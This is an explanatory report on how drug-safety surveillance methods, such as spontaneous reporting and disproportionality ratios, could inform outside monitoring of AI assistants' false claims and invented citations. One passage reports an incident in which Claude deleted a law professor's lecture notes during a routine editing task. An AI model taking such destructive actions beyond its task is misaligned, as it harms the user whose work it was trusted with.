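# Drug safety surveillance as a model for independent monitoring of AI assistants' accuracy and citations

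## What is post-market drug surveillance, and why compare AI assistants to medicines?

Post-market surveillance means checking a medicine's safety and quality after it goes on sale. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) oversee most of it, and they get much of their information from doctors, patients, manufacturers and university researchers. The branch that deals with harm is called pharmacovigilance. Another branch deals with quality, meaning whether the tablets contain what is listed on the packet.

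Since about 2020, some researchers have argued that artificial intelligence needs something similar to post-market drug surveillance. Their argument is relevant to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which answer questions in prose, often after a web search and with links. Developers (the companies that build and run these products) test them before release, but hundreds of millions of people then ask questions that no tester thought of. Outsiders would like to measure for themselves how often the answers are false or include links that don't support them. Drug regulators have worked on a comparable problem for about sixty years.

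### Why trials cannot settle a drug's safety

Before a regulator approves a drug, the manufacturer tests it on volunteers and patients. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that these studies generally enrol no more than 3,000 people. The participants also differ from the patients who later take the drug, because trials tend to leave out the youngest and oldest people, those with several illnesses and those who take other medicines.

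The number of patients studied limits how small a risk can be ruled out, and statisticians summarise this limit in the "rule of three". Suppose a drug causes a certain harm in a proportion *p* of the people who take it. The chance that *n* patients all escape the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, the usual convention. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3, and for small risks ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take it, there could be as many as 2,000 cases.

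The *n* in the formula counts only people who took the drug. If half the people in a trial of 3,000 received a placebo, *n* is 1,500 and the ceiling doubles to 1 in 500. European product information, as Balendran and colleagues describe it, labels a side effect "rare" when it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, and "very rare" when it affects fewer. A trial of 3,000 people cannot exclude a risk in either band, even if no one in it has the side effect. Lowering the ceiling to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients taking the drug with no cases.

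Even this is optimistic, since the rule assumes that somebody recognises the harm when it happens. Doctors notice a bizarre skin reaction, but they can't tell which heart attacks in elderly patients were caused by the drug and which would have happened anyway. Only a comparison between large groups will show the extra heart attacks.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe limb malformations in thousands of babies before its withdrawal in 1961. In response, Britain set up its Yellow Card reporting scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling national reports in 1968. Modern reporting systems grew out of these responses.

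### The four instruments

Surveillance after approval relies on four instruments, which differ in who does the work and in what they can find.

| Instrument | Who runs it | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | Regulators collect them; clinicians, patients and manufacturers send them | Suspected harms, including ones nobody expected |
| Market sampling | Regulators and official laboratories; sometimes university groups or charities | Products with the wrong content, strength or purity |
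| Studies in health records | Regulators and academic researchers | How much more often a harm occurs among people who took the drug |
| Duties on manufacturers | Regulators impose them; manufacturers carry them out | Problems visible in the company's own files and complaints |

A spontaneous report is an unsolicited account of a suspected harm. It describes an adverse event, which is a harmful occurrence after someone took a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. Americans send these reports through the FDA's MedWatch programme, and European reports go to the EMA's database, EudraVigilance. The FDA's database was for years called the Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), but newer work such as *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) cites it as the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Analysts search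 these databases for drugs and harms that appear together more often than chance would suggest. Such a pattern is called a signal, and it justifies an investigation but does not prove that the drug caused the harm.

Reports lack a denominator (the number of people who took the drug), so researchers cannot turn a count of harms into a rate. Health records help to fill that gap. *Machine learning model combining features from algorithms with different analytical methodologies* describes them as following a patient over time and holding diagnoses and laboratory results alongside the drugs the patient received. Researchers can therefore compare people who took a medicine with people who did not. The FDA's Sentinel system does this across the records of many health organisations.

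Manufacturers must also pass on reports of harm they receive and, at set points in a drug's life, submit an updated report on its safety. They also carry out recalls, removing or correcting products that break the rules. Balendran and colleagues report that the United States averages more than 1,300 drug recalls a year, over half of them for faults that could cause temporary or serious health problems.

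Spontaneous reports and market sampling detect different problems, though they are easy to confuse. Spontaneous reports are part of pharmacovigilance, which mostly looks for harm from correctly made drugs. Thalidomide, for example, would have harmed babies even if every tablet had met its specification. Market sampling checks whether a product matches its label. Testers buy the medicine as ordinary customers would, and a laboratory measures it against a published standard. No one has to fall ill before a product is tested, and a failed test is only weak evidence that anyone has.

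Some quality defects are discovered only through reports of harm, because patients know when they feel ill but rarely know that a tablet contains the wrong dose. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* describes a test of an automatic alarm on 13 past problems in EudraVigilance. The alarm caught eight, and every quality defect among those eight surfaced through a rise in reports of harm rather than through reports that the product was faulty.

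### How an AI assistant answers, and three ways it fails

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. The model can answer a question from patterns learned in training, without retrieving any documents. Many assistants can also search first. Software turns the question into search queries, then adds extracts from the pages a search engine returns to the model's input, alongside the question. The model writes an answer and marks which extract goes with which sentence, and the product shows those marks as links. Some products instead match links to the text after the model has written it.

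Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a sentence agrees with the page behind its link. The model can misread an extract, merge two pages into one statement, or fill a gap from its training. Three different failures can result:

- **A false claim.** A claim is one checkable statement within an answer, and this one is wrong.
- **A citation to a page that does not exist.** This happens most readily when the model composes a reference from memory, because a plausible title and web address are just more text to it.
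- **A real page that does not support the claim.** The link opens, but the page contradicts the sentence or has nothing to say on the point.

Suppose an assistant says that a museum opened in 1931 and links to the museum's website. If the museum opened in 1913 but its website misprints the year as 1931, the claim is false but the citation supports it. If 1931 is right but the linked page lists only ticket prices, the claim is true but the citation doesn't support it. A single accuracy score would not distinguish these cases, so testers have to mark truth and citation support separately.

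The checks also differ in difficulty. A tester can establish that a cited page never existed by opening the link and ruling out that the page has moved or closed. Judging whether a page supports the assistant's sentence requires reading the page. Judging whether the sentence is true requires a better source than the assistant had, and there may not be one for a contested or very recent matter. A link is a little like the label on a medicine. It identifies what the sentence is supposed to be based on, and an outsider can compare that with the page's contents without first settling what is true.

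### How many people are exposed

In early December 2026 OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 28 October that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two products can't be ranked by these figures because one is weekly and the other monthly. OpenAI also acknowledges that its figure can count people with several accounts or devices more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

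At this scale, small error rates matter for the same reason that a risk of 1 in 1,000 matters in a popular drug. If each of 1.2 billion users received just one answer a week, and one answer in a thousand contained a damaging falsehood, there would be 1.2 million damaging answers every week. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody outside the companies knows how many answers the assistants give, or how many of those are to factual questions. Rijo notes that Alphabet's results do not even include daily use.

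Users also don't all get the same product. According to OpenAI's figures, about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays. Google restricted free Gemini accounts to the Flash-Lite model on 9 October, and its newer Gemini 4 Argon is available to consumers only on paid plans. Someone who tests Gemini on a paid account may therefore be testing a model that free users can't use.

### Who proposed the comparison

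The idea of monitoring algorithms the way drugs are monitored took shape in hospitals. Peter Embí, a physician who works on medical computing, used the word "algorithmovigilance" before he published on it. Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement* reports that he called on a conference panel for systematic monitoring of algorithms for expected and unexpected effects on health. He argued that even late-stage drug trials on thousands of people miss some adverse events, and that the same would be true of software once hospitals used it on new populations.

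Embí made the case for algorithmovigilance in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), a summary from the institute he then led, defines the term as the "evaluation, monitoring, understanding, and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare". He was responding to a study by IBM scientists of ways to remove bias from software that predicts postpartum depression. His concern was therefore a tool that works worse for some patients than for others, which is a different problem from a chatbot giving a bad link. He also recognized early that the parallel with drugs was imperfect, because an algorithm's effects depend on where a hospital installs it and who uses it, often more than a drug's do. *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (Embí, 2024) presents as an example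 a system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where the monitoring is done by the center's own teams, who have access to the software and the patients.

Balendran and colleagues turned the analogy into a programme. They took five practices from drug safety and proposed a counterpart for each in medical AI:

- evaluation that continues after approval, at new sites and at later dates;
- case reports of what they call "adverse AI-system reactions", open to patients and staff as well as developers;
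- shared vocabularies, so that two hospitals describe the same fault in the same words;
- investigation of causes, where engineers reproduce the error and then remove components one at a time to find the culprit;
- published tables of known adverse events, by frequency and seriousness.

Balendran and colleagues write that the ideas apply beyond health care. Some do, but much of their list assumes the developer's cooperation. An outsider can ask an assistant the same question again to see whether an error returns, roughly as a doctor restarts a drug to see whether a rash comes back, but cannot inspect the assistant's internal workings. Balendran and colleagues also point out that AI systems are far easier to update than drugs, which weakens any comparison between this month's fault and last month's.

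Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, brought the comparison closer to AI assistants, though still within medicine. They expect surveillance of language models to face the same problems as surveillance of medicines, because people use products for unapproved purposes, clinicians under-report, and thorough monitoring is expensive. They add that a model may give different outputs to the same input even at settings meant to remove randomness.

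*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, was the first of these proposals to go beyond health care. It includes a chapter on adverse event reporting for the most capable general-purpose models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues borrow the term from medical systems such as FAERS, but they also draw on aviation and cybersecurity. They favour a government-run scheme in which developers must report and users may. They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, such as material harms to life, property or financial interests. That suits their purpose, but it would leave out most errors in ordinary answers. A wrong date with an irrelevant link does no harm that anyone would report, and a reader who believes the date does not know there is anything to report.

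### What independent monitoring means

In this report, independent monitoring means that outsiders repeatedly measure a deployed product without the developer's data, cooperation or money. This excludes one-off tests, since the product may change a week later, as well as tests before release and audits by contractors whom the developer pays. Bommasani and colleagues similarly distinguish contractors from true third parties, whose judgement the public can trust more readily because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. They also note that developers' terms of service often prohibit research into safety and trustworthiness, and that researchers who ignore these terms risk losing their accounts. People who buy medicines rarely face this obstacle.

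These conditions rule out studies like those done with health records, which would need the developer's logs of real conversations, and duties on developers, which would need a legislature to impose them. Outsiders can collect user reports, but only about errors that users have noticed. Market sampling depends least on other people, because a tester needs only an ordinary account, a set of questions and a standard for marking the answers.

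## How do voluntary reports reveal a drug's harms, and what do they miss?

Suppose a doctor in Leeds admits a 58-year-old woman with jaundice and a failing liver, three weeks after she started taking a new tablet, drug X. The doctor suspects the tablet but can't prove it caused the damage. Doctors in other cities may have similar patients and suspicions without knowing about each other. Spontaneous reporting systems bring such cases together.

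In Britain, the doctor would fill in a Yellow Card. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the scheme and has collected more than 1.3 million reports. According to the MHRA, the public now contributes more reports than any other group, although patients could not report until 2005. Alison Cave, the agency's chief safety officer, writes in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* that it handles around 60,000 reports in an average year.

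In the United States, the FDA moved the contents of FAERS into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026. The new system also replaces VAERS, the separate vaccine database, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. Lakhan (2026) analysed more than 32 million AEMS reports in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System*. Studies of older data still use the name FAERS.

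National regulators also send their reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. It held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026 (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*). The VigiBase and FAERS totals can't be added together because about 11.1 million reports are in both (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*).

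### From the clinic to the database

EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) sets out the international minimum for a valid report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected product and at least one adverse event. A patient's initials, age or sex is enough to make them identifiable, according to guidance from RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation. The reporter does not have to show that the drug caused the event, as the MHRA (2026) reminded the public in November. Doctors would usually not report if they had to prove the cause first.

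If the Leeds doctor tells the manufacturer instead of the regulator, the company has to pass the case on. Reports that qualify for fast handling must reach the regulator within 15 calendar days. If one of the four elements is missing, the company has to try to obtain it.

Staff then translate the doctor's words into a standard vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). "Yellow skin" and "icterus" both become "jaundice", so a computer can count them together. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 different terms in use across four databases. Terms this specific can also separate similar cases. If one doctor reports "liver failure" and another reports "hepatic necrosis", analysts who search for only one of these terms will miss the other patient.

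The next step is to remove duplicates. A doctor and a patient may both report the same liver failure, and the manufacturer may forward its own version. If a journal publishes the case, several companies may find the article and each report the case again. Barrett and colleagues built software that compares reports in pairs and scores their similarity. A match on a rarely reported drug adds more to the score than a match on paracetamol, because reports about two different patients are less likely to share the rarer drug.

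The software still makes many mistakes. The researchers checked a sample of the medicine reports it had paired as duplicates and found that 54 percent of the pairs were correct, compared with 41 percent for the older method. The software found between 40 and 86 percent of known duplicates, depending on the test set. With a different matching rule, Panajotovikj and Mestres reduced FAERS from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million.

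### Finding pairs that occur too often

After this cleaning, software counts how often each drug appears with each adverse event. A report that lists three drugs and two events adds one to the count for each of six drug-event pairs, so drugs that played no part in the harm also enter the tables. Disproportionality analysis is the search for pairs that occur more often than expected.

In a hypothetical database, 20 of the 1,000 reports about drug X mention liver failure, as do 400 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs.

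| | Liver failure | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 400 | *d* = 99,600 | 100,000 |

The **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR) compares two shares. Liver failure makes up 2 percent of the reports about drug X and 0.4 percent of the reports about other drugs:

PRR = (*a* / (*a* + *b*)) / (*c* / (*c* + *d*)) = 0.02 / 0.004 = 5

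The **reporting odds ratio** (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, dividing reports of liver failure by reports of everything else:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (20 × 99,600) / (980 × 400) ≈ 5.1

The two are close because liver failure is a small part of both rows. The **information component** (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses for VigiBase, takes a different route. It compares the 20 reports with the number that would appear if drug X and liver failure had nothing to do with each other. Of all 101,000 reports, 420 mention liver failure and 1,000 concern drug X, so the expected number *E* is 1,000 × 420 / 101,000, or about 4.16. Then:

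IC = log₂((*a* + ½) / (*E* + ½)) = log₂(20.5 / 4.66) ≈ 2.1

An IC of zero means the pair is reported as often as expected, and each additional unit means the ratio of observed to expected reports doubles. Adding one half to both counts keeps very small numbers from producing extreme ratios. If analysts expect 0.01 reports and receive one, the plain ratio is 100, but with the halves it is only about 3. Without this correction, single odd reports would fill the top of every list.

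Analysts also check whether chance could explain the excess. Panajotovikj and Mestres flag a pair when it has at least five reports and the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its PRR is above 1. For drug X the interval runs from about 3.2 to 7.8, so the pair passes easily. Duplicate reports could still have inflated the PRR, which would fall to about 3 if eight of the 20 reports were copies.

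### From a flagged pair to a decision

This rule flagged 1.6 million drug-event pairs in FAERS, or 21.1 percent of the total. Most of them can't be new side effects. Some are side effects that doctors already know about, and others come from the illness being treated. Diabetes drugs, for example, often appear with high blood sugar because the people who take them have diabetes. A statistical screen is therefore useful only for choosing which reports to read.

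Europe's EudraVigilance database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, including follow-ups to earlier ones, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, some of them from the medical literature. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year. EMA had validated 33 of them, and the other 27 had come through national regulators. EudraVigilance data was part of the evidence for about 85 percent of the 60.

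Reviewers read each report to judge whether the harm began after the patient took the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped, and whether something else could explain it. A common aid is the Naranjo scale, which has ten scored questions. According to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, a total of 9 or more classes the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible" and anything lower as "doubtful".

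The Leeds patient's case gets two points because her liver failed after she started drug X, one if she improved after stopping it, and one because blood tests confirmed the damage. If her doctors also ruled out other causes, it gets two more, and the total of 6 makes the drug a probable cause. If she had viral hepatitis, it loses a point instead, and the total of 3 makes the drug only a possible cause. The reviewer can't tell which total applies if the report doesn't mention hepatitis tests.

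Even well-informed doctors are unreliable judges of whether a drug caused harm in a single case. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a placebo-controlled trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide. The investigators, who did not know which patients were on the drug, attributed five deaths to it, but three of those five patients were on the placebo.

A signal that passes review can lead to a new warning, a new check on patients or a recall. The MHRA's list of results from one year's Yellow Card reports includes advice about pancreatitis in people who take weight-loss medicines, liver tests for people who use certain menopause treatments, and the recall of a mislabelled batch of paracetamol.

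### Why the ratios are not risks

The reports don't show how many people took drug X, so a PRR of 5 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. Twenty cases would be 1 in 500 if 10,000 people took it and 1 in 100,000 if two million did, but the PRR would be 5 either way. The FDA therefore warns users of its public dashboard that they can't estimate how often an event occurs from the reports.

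The ratio also depends on what else people report about the drug. Suppose that drug X tastes unpleasant and 1,000 more patients report nausea. Liver failure now makes up 1 percent of the drug's reports instead of 2, and the PRR drops to 2.5, although it is as dangerous to the liver as before.

The share of reports that record serious outcomes is also misleading. Of the FAERS reports that record an outcome, 11.7 percent record a death. Panajotovikj and Mestres point out that this figure greatly overstates how often reactions are fatal, because people are much less likely to report mild ones.

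### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gives the best-known estimate of the share of adverse reactions that go unreported. It covers 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for adverse reactions, in hospitals or general practices, and then worked out what share had never reached a reporting system. The median was 94 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent.

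Analysts can't reliably correct for under-reporting by multiplying, because nobody knows what share of drug X's reactions is reported. The 20 reported cases of liver failure stand for about 330 if the share is 6 percent, about 110 if it is 18 percent, and 1,000 if it is 2 percent. The studies differed in country, setting and method, so analysts can't assume that the median applies to a given drug.

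Even serious reactions often go unreported. In the general practice studies that counted them separately, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 80 percent for serious or severe reactions and 95 percent for all reactions. In hospital studies, it was 95 percent even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin come away from the body. Doctors there treated 674 episodes over six years, but the national system received reports of only 4 percent of them. Reporting was much higher at an Australian hospital, where 71.6 percent of patients with severe skin reactions had reports.

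*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* mentions a survey in which only 43 percent of general practitioners knew they had a professional duty to report adverse drug reactions. Reporting also depends on the type of product. Cave said in November 2026 that reporting rates are low for medical devices, including those that use artificial intelligence.

The ratios can stay accurate even when many harms go unreported. Suppose that doctors report only one in ten of the harms they see from drug X and one in twenty of those from other drugs. The numbers in the first row of the table shrink by one factor and those in the second row by another, so the ROR does not change. It also stays the same if doctors report liver failure more readily than nausea, provided they do so equally for every drug, because the change applies to a whole column. The ROR is distorted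 when something affects a single cell by making people more likely to report one particular harm from one particular drug.

### Publicity, age and masking

Publicity has that effect. If a newspaper links drug X to liver failure and doctors begin to report three times as many of the cases they see, the 20 reports become 60 and the ROR rises from about 5 to about 15, although the drug has not changed. Actual surges can be much larger, as happened in New Zealand when a thyroid tablet's new formula became a news story. An analyst who sees only the database may find it hard to tell such a surge from a real increase in harm.

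Lawyers submit 2.5 percent of FAERS reports, a larger share than in the other databases that Panajotovikj and Mestres compared. Since 2015, digestive cancers have made up a growing share of the lawyers' reports, which may reflect litigation over heartburn drugs.

The number of reports also changes as a drug gets older. In 1984 the British researcher J. C. P. Weber described how reports about anti-inflammatory drugs climbed for about two years after launch and then declined, although doctors went on prescribing them. A new drug could therefore look worse than an old one simply because doctors were still watching it closely. But in 2014 American researchers looked for this pattern in FDA reports on 62 newer drugs and found that most of the drugs did not follow it.

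Rule changes can change the number of reports for every drug at once. Reports to EudraVigilance rose after new European legislation took effect in 2012, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the rise mainly to non-serious reports from people who aren't health professionals. In FAERS, the share of reports from the Americas that concern medication errors and similar problems rose from 1.4 to 5.1 percent after 2015. Panajotovikj and Mestres suspect a change in coding habits rather than a real increase in errors.

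Masking does the opposite and hides a signal. Suppose another drug, Y, is notorious for damaging the liver, and 5,000 reports about it enter the database, 2,000 of them for liver failure. The comparison group now has 2,400 liver failures in 105,000 reports, or 2.3 percent. Drug X's share is still 2 percent, so its PRR falls from 5 to about 0.9 and the signal disappears. Analysts can recover it by removing drug Y's reports and recalculating, but they have to suspect the problem first.

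COVID-19 vaccines account for 13.9 percent of the reports in VigiBase and 57.8 percent of those in VAERS, enough to make this a practical worry. Panajotovikj and Mestres left the vaccines out of their signal calculations.

### Which harms the method suits

Voluntary reports work best for a harm that is rare without the drug, striking enough to make someone suspicious, and quick to follow a dose. RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, caused such a harm. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998 to protect infants against severe diarrhoea. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a blockage caused by one part of the bowel sliding into the next, compared with 1 of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. Chance could easily have produced that difference.

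By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after the vaccine, including 12 in which symptoms began within a week of a dose. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared the reports with the number expected by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and about 51 in 100,000 infants ordinarily developed intussusception each year, so about 15 would have fallen ill in the week after a dose even if the vaccine were harmless.

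The number of reports came close to the expected number of cases but did not exceed it. The CDC knew that VAERS receives only a fraction of cases, so the real number was probably well above the expected one. On 16 July, less than eleven months after approval, the CDC advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later studies with proper comparison groups put the extra risk at between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

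Voluntary reports are poor at revealing a harm that takes ten years to appear, because the patient and doctor may not think of a drug the patient stopped taking long before. They are also poor at revealing an increase in a condition that is already common, such as the heart attacks that the painkiller rofecoxib caused. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 elderly patients have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises this to 15. Among a million users, the drug would cause 5,000 additional heart attacks a year, and reports might never reveal it. A drug that destroyed the liver of 1 user in 10,000 would harm 100 people, but regulators would be much more likely to hear about it.

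## What would user reports reveal about errors in AI answers?

Most false answers from AI assistants are like the extra heart attacks a drug causes, which are harder to spot than liver failure because heart attacks are already common. A wrong date in an otherwise sensible answer does not stand out, and people believed wrong dates long before assistants existed. Experience with drugs therefore suggests that user reports should reveal conspicuous, new or severe failures, such as advice to eat a poisonous mushroom. They should be nearly useless for finding out how often an assistant is wrong, which assistant is wrong most often, or whether any of them is improving.

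### From a wrong answer to a public report

After an assistant makes an error, outsiders can count it only if the user notices it, blames the assistant, reports it, and does so somewhere public. Suppose assistants give 100 million wrong answers in a year. Users notice 5 percent of them and realise that the assistant was at fault, which leaves 5 million. They report 10 percent of those, and 1 percent of the reports are public:

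100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 5,000

At these percentages, which are only illustrative, outsiders see one report for every 20,000 errors and know none of the numbers on the left.

If the assistants make twice as many errors the next year, there will be 10,000 public reports. There will also be 10,000 if the number of errors stays the same but a newspaper story makes users more careful, so that they notice 10 percent of errors instead of 5. If errors doubled but users came to trust the assistants more and noticed only 2.5 percent of errors, the number of reports would not change from the year before.

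The same problem distorts rankings of assistants. Suppose assistant A gives 50 million wrong answers and assistant B gives 100 million. A's users are mostly professionals who notice 10 percent of its errors, while B's users notice 2 percent. With the other percentages unchanged, A receives 5,000 public reports and B receives 2,000, so A looks two and a half times as bad even though it made half as many errors.

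The mix of reported errors is misleading too. Suppose 100 million answers are wrong, of which 2 million cite invented sources and the rest contain subtler mistakes. If users notice half of the first group and 1 percent of the second, they notice 1 million answers with invented sources and 980,000 with subtler mistakes. Invented sources would then make up about half of the reports but only 2 percent of the errors. Drug analysts avoid some of these problems by comparing shares of reports instead of totals. That method fails when people notice one kind of error more readily in one product than in others, for example because that product displays its links more prominently.

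### Why users miss errors

A patient can notice a rash without knowing any pharmacology, but people often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't recognise a false one by reading it. They may find out later, when they arrive at a closed museum or a colleague corrects them, but by then they may not remember where they got the information.

People notice an assistant's mistaken actions more easily than errors in what it tells them. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a case in which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, deleted a Chicago law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task. The professor later recovered the files. If Claude had instead put a wrong date in the notes, he might have taught it for years.

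Even experts miss errors that they could find by checking. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million scientific papers for references to works that don't exist. They looked up 111 million references in large catalogues and measured how far the share without a match had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. They needed this baseline because typing mistakes and gaps in the catalogues also leave references unmatched. They estimated that papers from 2025 in the four collections they studied contained 146,932 invented citations, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

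Few of these invented citations were caught before publication. About 79 percent of those in papers submitted to arXiv, a site for research papers not yet peer reviewed, got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The researchers also tracked 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references that were posted on a similar site and later published in journals. The published versions still contained 85 percent of the invented citations. An invented source is one of the easiest errors to check, and reviewers and editors are better placed to notice one than most people who use an assistant.

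Users who notice an error usually have a thumbs-down button, but it sends their complaint only to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. A thumbs-down can also mean that the answer was false, too long or unwelcome, and a user who believes a false answer may well press thumbs-up.

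### What the public databases record

Outsiders have to rely on public collections. Three of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit organisation, the OECD's monitor and the French researcher Damien Charlotin's list of court decisions.

| Collection | Count in November 2026 | How an entry gets in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Numbering had reached 1,828 | People submit reports and editors search for more |
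| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards | Software selects and labels news stories |
| Charlotin's list | 2,334 cases | A court addresses the use of invented material, and Charlotin learns of it |

The AI Incident Database covers every kind of harm from AI, including scams and robotaxi crashes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database gained 148 entries from May to July 2026. Atherton classed 19 of them as failures in legal, journalistic and other formal records, such as invented citations. Zhao and colleagues' estimates for August 2025 total about 12,700 invented citations in scientific papers alone. The two figures cover different periods, and one incident can involve many citations, but the gap shows that little of the problem reaches the database.

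The errors that do get recorded tend to be conspicuous. In one entry, Gemini and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly misidentified a real photograph of a graveyard, taken after a strike on a school, as a picture of an unrelated disaster. In another, Grok reportedly labelled a real video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. Both errors concerned a war that journalists were already covering closely.

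The database's totals are not reliable evidence of a trend, because the number of entries depends on what the editors look for. The database gained 108 entries in the three months to January 2026, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton, and about 210 between the end of July and mid-November. Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, searched the local press for earlier cases and added a group of them. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The database is better suited to showing that a kind of failure has happened at least once and to helping researchers find the original accounts.

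The OECD's monitor is about ten times as large because software fills it from news coverage, but many of its entries have nothing to do with wrong answers. Those from 9 and 10 November included job cuts at the airline Qantas, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components, and Norway's limits on new data centres. An older entry, *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year*, records an audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested how often chatbots repeat false claims. The monitor counts the whole audit as one incident. The software also labelled one newspaper's story about the audit a "hazard", meaning possible future harm, but labelled other stories about it an "incident".

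That entry exists because NewsGuard went looking for errors, so no user had to notice one. The monitor can show which AI problems the press is covering, but its total is a poor measure of how often assistants are wrong.

### Courts, where opponents do the checking

Charlotin's list is the most useful of the three for studying false citations because someone other than the person who asked the question notices the errors. In a lawsuit, the opposing side gains by finding a mistake, and the judge can look up every case a lawyer cites.

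In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the earliest entries, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief with at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that when the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them $5,000 in June 2023. Without an opponent and a judge, they might never have discovered the error.

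Such errors also come from ordinary web searches. In autumn 2026 a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in England's High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a passage saying the Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search.

The list still misses most of what happens before a case reaches a judge's written decision. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and he does not try to track all false citations. The list therefore omits invented cases that a lawyer catches before filing or that the opponent never checks. It covers the United States especially well because American court records are easier to obtain, so it can't show whether American lawyers are more careless than others.

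The database is no better for ranking assistants. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, examined the 587 American entries that involved lawyers. Of these, 466 listed the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". About 57 named ChatGPT or one of its models, 14 named Claude and 5 named Gemini. These numbers may reflect which assistants lawyers use, or admit to using, as much as how often each one invents a case.

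Trends are harder to judge. The list has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. He may be right, but part of it is probably due to delays in recording cases. The list grew from 2,184 cases on 10 October to 2,334 in Robert's article of 23 November. At most 117 of the 150 added cases belong to the fourth quarter, which began on 1 October, so at least 33 belong to earlier periods. The counts for recent quarters are therefore likely to keep growing.

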